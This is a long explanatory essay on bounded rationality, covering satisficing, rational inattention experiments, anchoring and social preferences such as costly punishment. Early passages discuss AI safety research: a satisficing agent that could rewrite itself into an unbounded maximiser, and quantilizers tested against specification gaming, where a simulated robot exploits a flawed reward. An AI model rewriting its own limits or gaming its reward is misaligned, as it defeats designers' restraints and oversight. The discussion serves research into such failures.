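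Other readers pointed out that Sally could get the same result by deciding in advance to refuse the 9. Armstrong thought this strengthened his case, since a satisficer that chooses whole strategies would then act like a maximiser without being rewritten. But this holds only when nothing less than maximising reaches the target, because a satisficer with several good enough strategies can still choose among them as before. Another reader asked why a satisficer already above its threshold would change at all. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser would also satisfy it. This makes the change permissible, which is a weaker claim than his title suggests but still enough to worry a designer who was relying on the satisficer to restrain itself.

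The most serious objection was that Armstrong had capped the wrong quantity. His agent caps the expected number of paperclips, so it would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which has an expected number of 10. Several readers thought a satisficer should cap the actual number instead, counting any number above nine as nine. It would then reject the gamble as almost worthless and have no reason to become an uncapped maximiser. With this cap, Sally expects 8.5 whether she rewrites herself or not, because the tenth paperclip is worth nothing to her.

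Armstrong replied that this agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and he and his critic agreed that they differed only over terminology. A designer can put the threshold inside the utility function, and the agent will then optimise towards it with all its skill. The other choice is to apply the threshold to expected utility from outside, which lets the agent do anything that meets it, including things nobody would call settling for less. Similarly, a house seller who would be content with $200,000 may hire an estate agent and tell her to get as much as she can.

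Whether real AI systems would behave this way is a separate question. In a discussion of how AI models might acquire open-ended goals, Young (2026) objected that there is no empirical support so far for the idea that a system would become a maximiser to reduce its uncertainty. Young added that models trained to be helpful do stop when they have finished.

### Is it ever rational to take less than the best?

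Simon recommended satisficing to people who can't find the best option. The philosopher Michael Slote went further and argued that it can be rational to take less than the best even when you could have the best just as easily. In his example, a man selling his house accepts the first good offer, although he could wait a few days for a higher one without any cost or risk. He accepts because he is moderate in what he wants, not because he is anxious or in a hurry.

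Schmidtz defends satisficing only as a rule for when to stop searching. Someone at a cafeteria counter takes the first meal that is tasty and nutritious enough because she has other things to do. Looking for the best toothpaste can waste time, and so can looking for the best moment to stop looking. A person who wants her life as a whole to go as well as possible will therefore settle for good enough in many parts of it. But this reason no longer applies once the search is over. A seller who receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time, and prefers the larger, can't justify taking the smaller one by calling it satisfactory, because the larger one is satisfactory too.

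Slote replies that rational people don't need a reason for every choice. A woman may grab a blouse from the wardrobe without being able to explain why she took that one. Schmidtz agrees that it can be rational to leave the choice to impulse, especially if she has a train to catch. But he denies that this makes it rational to take the worse of two options after seeing clearly which is better.

*We Are Optimizers*, a philosophical paper on this debate, turns the objection into a general argument. If someone has a good reason for taking the merely satisfactory option, that option must have some value that the supposedly better one lacks. The reason is good enough only if this value makes up the whole difference between the two options, in which case the satisfactory option was at least as good and the person was optimising.

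The paper applies this to a holidaymaker on the Italian Riviera who turns down a trip to Rome, although she would be happier there. She has seven days left. Each is worth 10 on the Riviera and 12 in Rome, but the journey takes a day and the hassle subtracts 2. Staying is worth 7 × 10 = 70 and going is worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70, so she loses nothing by staying. If the hassle subtracted only 1, going would be worth 71 and she would be failing to optimise by staying.

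This is a strong argument about what is rational, because Slote has to say what the smaller offer has in its favour, and whatever he names can then be counted. It is much weaker as a description of people, because the hassle is set at 2 only to explain why she stayed. Schmidtz complains that treating all satisficing as subtle optimising credits people with calculations they often don't perform, and couldn't perform with the information they have. *We Are Optimizers* concedes that people may sometimes satisfice without thinking, because of their character, though it sees nothing obviously rational in that. A function meant to capture human behaviour has to cover these unthinking choices too.

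### Biases people might want to keep

Schmidtz allows that some people may want moderation for its own sake. If Slote's seller is one of them, moderation belongs in his utility function, and taking a modest price isn't a failure to optimise. *Terminal Bias* (2012), a post on LessWrong, asks whether the same is true of habits we usually call biases. Its title comes from "terminal values", the things people want for their own sake.

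The post began as a reply to people who said their utility functions included risk aversion, by which the author meant something like always planning for the worst case. This saves a great deal of computation and works well against clever opponents, as in chess, which could explain how people came to do it. The author concluded that it was a useful shortcut, not something worth wanting for itself, and took a similar view of the desire for justice. If a two-month course could reliably turn a murderer into a good neighbour for a few thousand dollars, those who value punishment for itself would still choose prison, and the author admitted to having no argument that would change their minds.

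*Terminal Bias* runs into trouble with love, which also has an evolutionary history and might be replaced by something more efficient. The author didn't want it replaced. *Terminal Bias* ends by giving up the sharp distinction between biases and values, concluding that all such habits are values of some sort and that we should override those that most sabotage the rest. One commenter objected that love had sabotaged their other values too, since they had made career sacrifices for it, but they didn't regret them. So we can't use sabotage to sort biases from values until we know how much each value matters, which the utility function was supposed to specify.

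Even if people value some of their biases, it doesn't follow that they value failing. The commenter would presumably have been glad to keep both the love and the career. They lost the career for something they wanted, and a utility function can easily represent that trade-off. To want failure for itself, they would have to turn down the chance to have both because it involved no loss. Many errors also bring nothing in return. Another commenter was unsure how far biases and values overlap, but could see no benefit in the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone.

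### Putting the limit in the decision rule

The best reply to these difficulties is to keep the utility function and change how the agent uses it. U still ranks the 10 above the 7, but the agent's rule is no longer to take the highest-ranked option. When it takes the 7, it falls short by the standard of U, and nobody has to explain the failure away or write a function that refers to itself. Simon's search rule limited the agent in this way. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed another such limit for powerful AI systems, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a way of making satisficing precise.

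A quantilizer needs a utility function, a fraction *q*, and a base distribution, such as how likely a person is to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top *q* of the base distribution, and picks at random from what is left. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines the probability of an action above the cut-off as D(a)/q, where D(a) is its probability in the base distribution. An action on the cut-off gets whatever probability remains, and those below it get none.

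The woman's choices on the hard problems can serve as the base distribution. With *q* = ½, the quantilizer keeps the better half of what she does:

| Option | The woman | Quantilizer, q = ½ | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 10 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Worth 7 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Worth 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average value | 4 | 8 | 10 |

If *q* is 1, the quantilizer copies her exactly. If it is 1/6 or less, the quantilizer takes the 10 every time.

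Taylor wanted to limit the damage when the utility function is wrong. Suppose it gives a very high score to making money by crashing the stock market, because nobody thought to include the harm. If a human trader would do this on one occasion in 1,000, a maximiser that could do it would do it every time, while a quantilizer with *q* = ½ would do it at most once in 500. A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. MIRI reports that, likewise, choosing from the top 10 per cent of actions has an expected cost at most ten times that of following the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

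This also answers Armstrong's point that building a maximiser may be an excellent way to satisfice. If people hardly ever build one, a quantilizer will hardly ever build one either, provided that *q* isn't too small.

Unlike the agent with a fixed shortfall, the quantilizer falls further short when choices are harder, as the woman does. When a choice is easy, she always takes the 10, so a quantilizer based on her easy choices does too. But this pattern comes entirely from the base distribution, which somebody has to obtain by watching or modelling her. Neither U nor *q* contains anything about small print. The quantilizer also leaves out her three worst mistakes. It makes all of them only when *q* is 1, and then the utility function has no effect on its choices.

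A quantilizer doesn't think less than a person either. It has to rank the options correctly before it can discard the bottom half, and the woman couldn't rank them. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing takes a lot of computing for the advantage it brings, and that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model supplying its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful.

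The evidence that the method works as a safety measure is mixed. Carey tested it on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, the designer wanted a hopping robot to travel forwards but rewarded it for leaning forwards, and a system trained to maximise the reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers at the real goal in all three tasks. The quantilizer that used the top 1 per cent did much better than simple imitation of human players on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Carey also showed that Taylor's guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how far the flawed reward can underrate an action. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limits on how hard an agent optimises will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because they restrict everything the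 agent does.

When the aim is to describe people, the more basic difficulty is that the base distribution shows how often the woman makes mistakes but doesn't explain why small print causes them. A theory that explained this could predict her mistakes on a page she had never read.

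## Can the limits on thinking be written as costs?

The woman who misunderstood the small print may have had better uses for her time than reading all of it. If so, we can keep her utility function unchanged, add a cost of thinking, and work out her best choice given that cost. Economists call the most developed version of this idea rational inattention, in which a person chooses how much information to process, at a cost, before deciding. Her best plan then allows for some mistakes, and we should expect more of them when reading is harder or less is at stake.

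Christopher Sims (2003) brought the model into economics in *Implications of Rational Inattention*. He measured information using entropy, a measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. The person maximises

expected payoff − λ × (uncertainty before looking − average uncertainty after looking),

where λ is the cost of a unit of information. Uncertainty is −Σ p ln p, added up over all the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. Someone who is sure has an uncertainty of zero, and someone torn between two equally likely possibilities has an uncertainty of ln 2, or about 0.69. The model doesn't assume that she reads in any particular way. She may study one clause or skim the whole page, whichever gives the better return.

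### How many mistakes are worth making

Suppose the shopper finds two kettles on a shelf. One is worth £1 more to him than the other, but the boxes look alike and each kettle is equally likely to be the better one. If he examines them until he has a chance p of picking the better one, he gains p pounds on average compared with always taking the worse one. The examination costs him λ × (0.69 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)). Raising p slightly brings in £1 per unit of p and costs λ ln(p/(1 − p)) per unit, so he should stop when these are equal, which happens at

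p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/λ)).

| Cost of a unit of information (λ) | Chance of picking the better kettle | Spent on information | Left over | Left over if he makes certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 0.73 | £0.11 | £0.62 | £0.31 |
| £0.50 | 0.88 | £0.16 | £0.72 | £0.65 |
| £0.25 | 0.98 | £0.15 | £0.83 | £0.83 |

When information costs £1 a unit, he chooses wrongly 27 per cent of the time under the best plan. Paying for enough information to be certain would leave him worse off than picking blindly, which costs nothing and gains him 50p on average.

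Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, solved the problem for any number of options and any beliefs. The chance of choosing option *i* is

P(i) = e^((vᵢ + αᵢ)/λ) / Σⱼ e^((vⱼ + αⱼ)/λ),

where vᵢ is what the option is really worth and αᵢ is a weight that depends on how good it looked beforehand. If all the options looked alike, the weights cancel out and leave the logit formula, which economists already used to predict choices. AI researchers call the same assumption Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. The usual derivation assumes that people misjudge each option by a random amount with one particular distribution, and Matějka and McKay saw no clear economic or psychological reason for that distribution. Their own derivation needs only a price on information.

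Under expected utility, the shopper may choose at random but never has to. Here the cost of information rises more and more steeply as he approaches certainty, so 73 per cent is strictly better than any other figure. This holds only if he is unsure at the start. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, a paper on inattentive raters in AI training, points out that the formula doesn't apply when the difference in payoffs is fixed in advance. The shopper then has nothing to find out, so he takes the better kettle.

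The weights matter for the woman with the small print, who took the option worth 0 more often than the one worth 10 when the choice was hard. The formula can't produce this if the options looked alike beforehand. She fits the model only if the option worth 0 looked best before she read anything, perhaps because it had the lowest headline price, and if headline prices are usually a good guide. If low headline prices usually hid a bad deal, a rationally inattentive person would know that and allow for it. The model assumes that her beliefs about pages in general are correct, even if she doesn't know what is on this one.

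### Looking for behaviour that no cost can explain

An observer can't see what attention costs someone, so a test has to work whatever the cost is. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) gives the conditions under which a cost of information could explain a person's mistakes. To apply them, an observer needs to know the true state of affairs each time and see the same person face the same problem often enough to estimate how often she makes mistakes.

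A cost of attention can explain people's choices only if those choices meet two conditions. First, people must make the best use of whatever they have learned. A woman who bets on red more often when blue is the winning colour than when red is fails this condition, because she could do better with the same information by reversing her bets. Second, people must not be able to gain by moving attention from one problem to another. Suppose she is right 80 per cent of the time when a correct answer pays £5, and 70 per cent of the time when it pays £95. Her average earnings are £4 and £66.50, or £70.50 in all. If she had swapped the two levels of attention, she would have earned £3.50 and £76, or £79.50, for the same total effort, so no cost of attention can explain her choices.

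Dean and Neligh (2017), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, gave students in New York problems of this kind, building on earlier experiments by Caplin and Dean. Each screen showed 100 red and blue balls. In the basic task, either 49 or 51 were red, and the student chose between bets that paid off in one case or the other. There was no time limit, so anyone could count the balls and always be right, but very few did. Students also had little reason to hurry, since they had to stay in the laboratory until everyone had finished.

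Fifty-two of them repeated the task for rewards of 5, 40, 70 and 95 points, which counted towards the chance of winning $40. Average accuracy rose from 67 per cent at the lowest reward to 75 per cent at the highest, and 81 per cent of the students showed no significant violation of either condition. Dean and Neligh call this an undemanding test, and it treated each student as meeting both conditions unless there was significant evidence otherwise.

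A smaller experiment with 28 students is better evidence that people adjust their attention. The students could take a safe 50 points or an option worth slightly less than 50 if there were 49 red balls and slightly more if there were 51. The difference was so small that they had little reason to look closely. The researchers then added a third option, worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51, so the number of red balls now mattered. When there were 51, students chose the second option 56 per cent of the time, up from 28 per cent. A person whose tastes vary at random but whose attention stays fixed can't become more likely to choose an option because another is added. Matějka and McKay had predicted this effect, because the new option gives people a reason to look, and some of those who look discover that one of the original options is best.

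Shannon's measure did much worse. Its formula fixes how fast accuracy must rise with the reward, and students' accuracy rose far too slowly. On average, they were right 67 per cent of the time for 5 points. A single person with that accuracy who followed the formula would be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time for 95 points. Averages can mislead when people differ, but individual students showed the same pattern. In 221 comparisons between reward levels, accuracy rose significantly too slowly for the formula in 66 and significantly too quickly in only 8.

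The formula also implies that mistakes should be equally common in all situations with the same payoffs. In another experiment, the number of red balls varied more widely, and students had to say whether it was above or below the midpoint. The formula predicts that they would make mistakes as often with 60 red balls as with 51. This prediction failed badly for balls. It was reasonably accurate when students had to find the most common letter in a grid and say whether it came early or late in the alphabet, presumably because neighbouring letters don't look more alike than distant ones. According to Dean, the version of the study published in 2023 found that the best-fitting costs allowed a more flexible response to rewards and made some situations harder to tell apart than others.

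### The danger of a cost for every habit

Each such change makes the model fit better and makes the fit less surprising. In the general theory the cost can take almost any form, and Dean and Neligh describe it as essentially a free parameter with many dimensions. It can even be infinite for every way of directing attention except one, so someone who never adjusts their attention still counts as rationally inattentive.

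Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) proved in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for any one set of starting beliefs, a suitable cost of information can reproduce the choices of any person in a broad class of random utility models. In these models, people know the options but their tastes fluctuate. An observer who sees only the choices therefore can't tell whether a shopper bought a kettle by mistake, because comparing them took too much effort, or because he preferred it that day.

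The theory rules out some behaviour, unlike the table that gave the shopper a point for whatever he did. In the rewards experiment, 17 per cent of the students significantly violated Caplin and Dean's condition on moving attention between problems. But the general theory lets costs vary in any way with people's starting beliefs, so the condition doesn't restrict how attention should change when those beliefs change.

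Shannon's measure predicts that when information costs £1 a unit, the shopper looks until he is 73 per cent sure of his choice. If he is already 80 per cent sure that the left-hand kettle is better, he shouldn't look at all. Dean and Neligh tested this with students. They first measured how sure the students became when the two cases were equally likely, then made one case more likely. Between 27 and 35 per cent of those who should have stopped looking always picked the likelier case, compared with 13 per cent or fewer of those who should have carried on. The students who should have stopped did so more often than the others, as predicted, but most of them did not stop.

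The best protection is to measure the cost separately from the choices it is meant to explain. Dean, Shih-Wei Woo and Laurence Maloney did this by paying people to hit a target on a monitor quickly. They first measured how much accuracy each person lost by moving faster. Then they made the target's value fall steadily to zero as time passed, and compared the speed each person chose with the best speed for someone of that ability. Thirteen of the 16 participants were statistically indistinguishable from optimal. This is much more convincing than a good fit with an adjustable cost, although hitting a target gives immediate feedback, which few purchases do.

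### The best program for a slow machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) approached the problem from computer science in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They didn't put a price on information. Instead, they took the machine as given and asked which program would do best on it. An agent is bounded optimal if it runs

the program, among those the machine can run, with the highest expected utility in its environment.

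One of their examples was a machine for sorting post. Suppose a letter arrives every two seconds. A quick program reads 80 per cent of addresses correctly and takes one second, while a careful one reads 95 per cent correctly and takes three. The careful program makes better decisions but too late, so the quick one is bounded optimal. On a processor twice as fast, the careful program takes a second and a half and becomes the better choice. In both cases the aim is to get letters to the right address.

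This definition applies optimisation to the agent's program rather than to the agent. The sorter runs its program without considering whether to read an address more carefully, and it missorts some letters even though no better program would fit on its machine. Finding the best program may be extremely difficult, so Russell and Subramanian also proposed a looser standard. Roughly, a program meets this standard if speeding up the machine by some fixed factor would let it do as well as the best program does at the original speed, however hard the problems become.

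Psychologists have applied the idea to people. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, proposed looking for the strategy that maximises

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and computing used,

among the strategies that a human brain can carry out. The researcher starts with the problem the mind has to solve, assumes what operations are available and what they cost, and derives the best strategy. If people behave differently, the researcher revises the assumptions about the brain and tries again.

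### Why guesses stay near their starting point

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to stay too close to the first number a person considers. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

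Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues (2018) offered an explanation in *The Anchoring Bias Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*. They assumed that people start from the anchor and improve their guess in small steps. Every step takes about the same time, but later steps remove less and less of the error. At some point another step is no longer worth the time, so people stop while their guess is still too near the anchor.

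For example, suppose the anchor is 64 away from the answer that unlimited thought would reach, and each step halves the remaining distance on average. Each unit of error costs 1p and each step costs 3p. Three steps cost 8p in error and 9p in time, or 17p in total. Four cost 4p + 12p = 16p, and five cost 2p + 15p = 17p, so the best plan is to take four steps and accept an error of 4. If each step costs 6p instead, the best plan is to take three and accept an error of 8. People can't take extra steps when the anchor is further away, because they would have to know the answer to know how far off it is. At 3p a step, they would still take four steps from an anchor 128 away, which would leave an error of 8, so more extreme anchors cause larger errors.

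The theory predicts that people will adjust less when the cost of time is high and more when the cost of error is high. The same researchers tested this in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (2018), in two experiments that varied the two costs separately. Both predictions held, whether participants came up with the anchor themselves or received it from the experimenters.

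Tversky and Kahneman had found, however, that paying people for accuracy didn't reduce anchoring, possibly because extra effort doesn't help much when people don't know whether the anchor is too high or too low. Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson (2010) found that incentives did make people adjust further when they knew which direction to go. The theory can therefore still explain how far people adjust, but it takes their starting point for granted. The cost of further steps doesn't explain why someone would make the poor choice of starting from a number on a wheel of fortune. Lieder and his colleagues can answer that the experimenters made people think of the number by first asking them to compare it with the true figure, and that a number mentioned in ordinary conversation is usually relevant.

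### Deciding how long to decide

The shopper needs time to use any of these formulas. To work out how long to examine the kettles, he has to estimate how quickly he will learn about them and how much a mistake would matter. He should first decide how long to spend on that estimate, but this decision also takes time, and so on. John Conlisk (1996) described this regress in *Why Bounded Rationality?* and noted that a problem that includes the cost of solving it is usually harder than the original one. Rational inattention avoids the regress only because it includes a cost for information about the kettles but none for working out how much information to gather.

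Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser (1988) studied whether such a sequence of decisions settles down. It can if each level matters less than the one before. Perhaps £8 depends on the choice of kettle, £1 on planning the search well, and 5p on planning the plan. If he would pay more than 5p to avoid even a moment's thought, he shouldn't plan the plan. But this helps only if he already knows roughly how much each level is worth, because having to calculate it would start the regress again.

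In *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, Barton Lipman (1991) constructed a set of options that included every way of deciding, every way of choosing among those ways, and so on. He showed that an agent's choice could be the best at all these levels at once, from the agent's own limited point of view. This shows that the idea of optimal limited thinking is coherent, but it doesn't give the shopper a method he could use in the shop.

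The most convincing way to stop the regress is to use a rule that was settled before the present decision. Russell and Subramanian's designer works out the program before the machine is switched on. A person can learn over the years that two shops are usually enough, and natural selection may have settled how long people hesitate over a noise in the dark. The cost of finding the rule is then spread over all its uses. If a rule takes ten hours to learn and applies to a thousand purchases, learning it adds 36 seconds to each.

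This solution makes optimality a claim about history, and that claim may be false. A rule that worked well in the shops where someone learned it may work badly online, where he can check another price with one click. If he keeps using the rule there, he is no longer balancing the present costs and benefits of thinking.

### A harder problem for a weaker mind

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks this approach gets bounded rationality backwards. In *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999), he and Peter Todd objected that optimising under constraints gives a supposedly limited mind almost unlimited knowledge and computing power to find the best moment to stop searching. A shopper with no limits only has to compare two kettles, but a rationally inattentive one has to compare every possible way of examining them and everything he might learn from each. Matějka and McKay note that when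 people choose from a continuous range, such as how much to save, economists need a computer to solve most versions of the model, and even then solutions can be hard to find.

Defenders reply that the researcher does the calculation to find out which simple strategy would work best, and the person merely uses that strategy, much as a cyclist stays upright without solving equations. Lieder, Griffiths and Paul Krueger (2017) gave this reply some support. They used a computer to work out near-optimal strategies for choosing between gambles when each piece of information had a price. It rediscovered a rule that Gigerenzer's group had long studied, which is to decide by the most important consideration and ignore the rest, and found a new rule that combined this one with satisficing. The two sides may therefore recommend the same behaviour but disagree about why people adopt it.

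The reply is good where people have had plenty of practice and feedback, as with the moving target. But good results alone can't show that anything in the mind is optimising. For example, Artinger and colleagues cite simulations in which traders bid at random within their budgets and the market still allocated goods efficiently.

Gigerenzer's objection is strongest where nobody can write the problem down. Artinger and colleagues borrow the statistician Leonard Savage's example of someone planning a picnic, who can't list everything that might happen. Even for chess, which has around 10¹²⁰ possible games, a best program for a given computer exists in principle, although nobody can find it. But a researcher studying the picnic first has to invent a list of what might go wrong and attach probabilities to it. The "optimal" strategy is then optimal for that list, and it may do worse than a rule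 of thumb when something else happens.

### The same wants on a faster machine

Unlike a utility function with failure written into it, a cost of thinking explains why the woman's mistakes happen mostly with small print, and predicts that they will stop when a friend reads the print to her.

It does this by describing how she chooses. In the formula for the kettles, the £1 represents what the shopper wants, and λ measures how hard it is for him to find out which kettle provides it. Better labels, reading glasses, a night's sleep or a different brain would change λ, but none of them would make the better kettle worth more to him. Simon made a similar point in a 1959 passage that Artinger and colleagues quote. He said that we can predict the behaviour of a perfectly adapted organism from its goals and environment, but that otherwise we also need to know a great deal about its internal structure.

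Some of the cost of thinking may depend on what people want. Reading contracts is boring and takes time from other things. Boredom and lost time happen to a person, so they can go into a utility function like any other outcome. To separate them from the shopper's preference between kettles, we can ask what he would do if someone told him which was better. He would take the better one, because he only wanted to avoid the work of finding out.

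Information costs him £1 a unit, and he picks the better kettle 73 times in 100. A machine with the same utility function, but with information at 25p a unit, picks it 98 times in 100. To make the machine choose as he does, its designer would also have to copy his λ, which his utility function does not specify.

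## Can altruism and costly punishment be written as preferences?

The donor knew how much money he had and where it was going, so neither slow thinking nor difficulty getting information explains why he gave away his £50. The woman who paid £1 to take £3 from a stranger understood the exchange just as well. To fit these two people's choices, a utility function has to represent what they want.

The donor's loss of money doesn't show that he failed to maximise utility. But according to Hodgson, many mainstream economists from the 1950s to the 1990s accepted on faith that people maximise payoffs, meaning the money or other explicit rewards that a game offers. Experiments have since produced a lot of evidence against this. The economist Herbert Gintis helped to collect it, but he still defended utility maximisation, because someone who gives up money may care about what other people get, intend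 or deserve. Economists call such concerns social preferences.

Hodgson thinks that altruism still doesn't fit. An altruist by definition gives something up, and if that loss outweighs the warm glow of helping, the altruist ends up with less utility, which no utility maximiser would choose. This is a good objection if utility means pleasure or well-being, but it doesn't affect a utility function that only summarises preferences. If the donor would rather feel slightly worse and know that the charity has the £50, the function can give that outcome the higher number.

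A utility function that can depend on anything could fit any gift, so a more useful test is whether people's choices fit one that depends only on how much money each person ends up with.

### Changing the price of generosity

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, applied the shoppers' consistency test to gifts. They asked 176 students on economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and another, anonymous student. Each student made eight choices, or eleven in the last session, and the experimenters paid out one at random. A point was worth 10 cents, but the number of points per token varied. When 40 tokens were worth 3 points each to the giver and 1 to the recipient, students passed on 8.0 tokens on average. When each token was worth 1 point to the giver and 3 to the recipient, they passed on 12.8.

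Eighteen students broke at least one of the consistency conditions. For 14 of them, a tiny change in their choices would have removed the contradiction, and only three had an efficiency index below 0.95. Andreoni and Miller therefore counted more than 98 per cent of the students as choosing consistently with some utility function of the two payoffs. The test was hard to pass by chance, since 78 per cent of simulated people who chose at random failed it with eight choices and 95 per cent with eleven.

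Many students fitted a very simple function exactly. Forty of them kept everything, 25 always made the two payoffs equal, and 11 gave each token to whoever would get more points from it. The results for two of the choices, in points for the giver and the recipient, look like this:

| Type of student | Utility function | Token worth 3 if kept, 1 if given | Token worth 1 if kept, 3 if given |
|---|---|---|---|
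| Selfish | own | 120 and 0 | 40 and 0 |
| Equalising | the smaller of own and other | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 |
| Total-maximising | own + other | 120 and 0 | 0 and 120 |

An observer who saw only the first choice would mistake the total-maximiser for a selfish person, and would have to see another choice at a different price to tell them apart. The remaining 57 per cent of students followed no pattern exactly. When Andreoni and Miller assigned each of them to the nearest type, 47 per cent of the whole group were closest to selfish, 30 per cent to equalising and 22 per cent to total-maximising.

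The researchers then used the functions to predict the results of other experiments. In one of their earlier studies, people played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Players cooperated 20 per cent of the time, and the functions predicted between 6 and 22 per cent. The prediction succeeded, though the range is wide. Eckel (2021), in a review also called *Giving according to GARP*, concluded that gifts respond to price and to the sum available much as purchases do.

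However, the amounts of money can't be all that matters. Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 23 per cent of the total when each point they gave up became one point for the other player. Two other studies used a "double-blind" procedure to make giving more anonymous, and average gifts were 9 and 15 per cent. Andreoni and Miller accepted that preferences might depend on anonymity, the framing of the decision or the sex of the other player. They hoped that preferences would shift systematically as these changed, so that choices could still be predicted.

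Their last session also tested whether people always want others to have more. The experimenters fixed the division of tokens and let each of 34 students decide what a token was worth, from nothing to 10 cents. A student with 10 tokens, facing someone with 130, could take $1 and let the other person have $13, or cut the value to 6 cents so that they got $0.60 and $7.80. Eight students made cuts like this, mostly when they had fewer tokens than the other person. Only four of the eight made choices that still fitted a well-behaved utility function, and that function couldn't always rise with the other person's money.

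### Paying to harm

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the first experiments on the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Responders who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and proposers who knew this would offer almost nothing.

People play it very differently. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had British students divide £20. Proposers offered 40 per cent on average, and almost half offered an equal split, which closely matches the results of an earlier meta-analysis. Responders often reject offers below 30 per cent, according to Wikipedia's *Ultimatum game*. Someone who refuses £4 out of £20 gives up £4 to deny the proposer £16.

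A large offer in an ultimatum game isn't necessarily generous, because even a selfish proposer has to worry about refusal. In a dictator game, such as Andreoni and Miller's experiment, the other player can't refuse. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of both games, cites evidence that people offer significantly more in the ultimatum game, so fairness alone doesn't explain their offers. Students also don't represent everyone. Hodgson notes that play differs significantly between cultures in the studies that Gintis and his colleagues ran. Researchers found people willing to pay for punishment in all 15 societies they studied, but the amount varied a great deal.

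The responder in an ultimatum game punishes someone who has treated her badly. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) studied punishment that mainly benefits other people. Macmillan's textbook summary, *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, describes their experiment. Four players each received 20 units of money and could put any amount into a common pool, which the experimenters increased and shared equally among the four. Contributing helped the group but cost the contributor money. In one condition, players could also give up one unit to take three from another player.

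The groups played six rounds with punishment and six without. Contributions rose from round to round when players could punish and fell when they couldn't. The experimenters formed new groups between rounds so that nobody met the same player twice. If punishment led a free-rider to contribute more, the benefit therefore went to other players and not to the punisher. Fehr and Gächter's evidence suggested that anger at free-riders was the immediate cause of the punishment.

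Even then, it isn't clear why the punisher paid. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) distinguishes a wish to harm someone who broke a norm from a wish to stop it happening again. Punishment usually serves both, because it hurts the target and tells him that he did wrong. If the target never found out that anyone had punished him, he would lose the money but learn nothing, so only someone who wanted revenge would have a reason to pay.

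### Envy and guilt as numbers

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function that could fit many of these results. For two people, it is

U = own − a × max(other − own, 0) − b × max(own − other, 0).

The number *a* measures envy, or how much it bothers someone to be a pound behind, and *b* measures guilt at being a pound ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that *b* is no larger than *a* and lies between 0 and 1. They kept it below 1 because a person with *b* above 1 would burn her own money to reduce her lead.

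Suppose the sum is £10 and the responder's share is *s*, which is less than half. The proposer keeps 10 − s, so he is ahead by 10 − 2s. Accepting gives the responder a utility of

s − a(10 − 2s).

If she refuses, they both get nothing and her utility is zero. She should accept when s is at least a(10 − 2s), which rearranges to

s ≥ 10a / (1 + 2a).

| Envy (a) | Smallest offer she accepts | Proposer keeps |
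|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | £10 |
| 0.5 | £2.50 | £7.50 |
| 1 | £3.33 | £6.67 |
| 2 | £4 | £6 |

A woman with an *a* of 2 refuses £3.90 and gets nothing. By her own preferences this is the better choice, because accepting would be worth 3.90 − 2 × 2.20 = −0.50 to her. She would never refuse an equal split, however envious she was.

The function can also fit costly punishment. With only two people, the one who is behind should pay £1 to take £3 from the other if *a* is above a half, because this narrows the gap by £2. In Fehr and Gächter's groups of four, each gap counts for a third, because Fehr and Schmidt average the envy and guilt over the other players. Suppose three players contributed everything and one contributed nothing. If only one cooperator punishes him, spending 1 unit to take 3, she closes her gap with him by 2 units but falls 1 unit behind each of the other two cooperators. The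 changes in envy cancel out and she has spent a unit, so she shouldn't punish him however envious she is.

She has a better reason to punish if she expects the other two to pay a unit each. Staying out would save her a unit, but it would leave her 2 units further behind the free-rider and 1 unit ahead of each punisher. Joining in is better if 2a/3 + 2b/3 > 1, which simplifies to a + b > 1.5. Whether she punishes therefore depends on what she thinks the others will do, even though the function depends only on money.

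Gifts are harder to explain. When someone divides £10 as she likes, each pound she gives costs her £1 and reduces her lead over the recipient by £2. If *b* is above a half, she should give £5, and if it is below a half, nothing. No value of *b* makes a gift of £2 her single best choice. A curved function could allow gifts in between, but it would need at least one more parameter.

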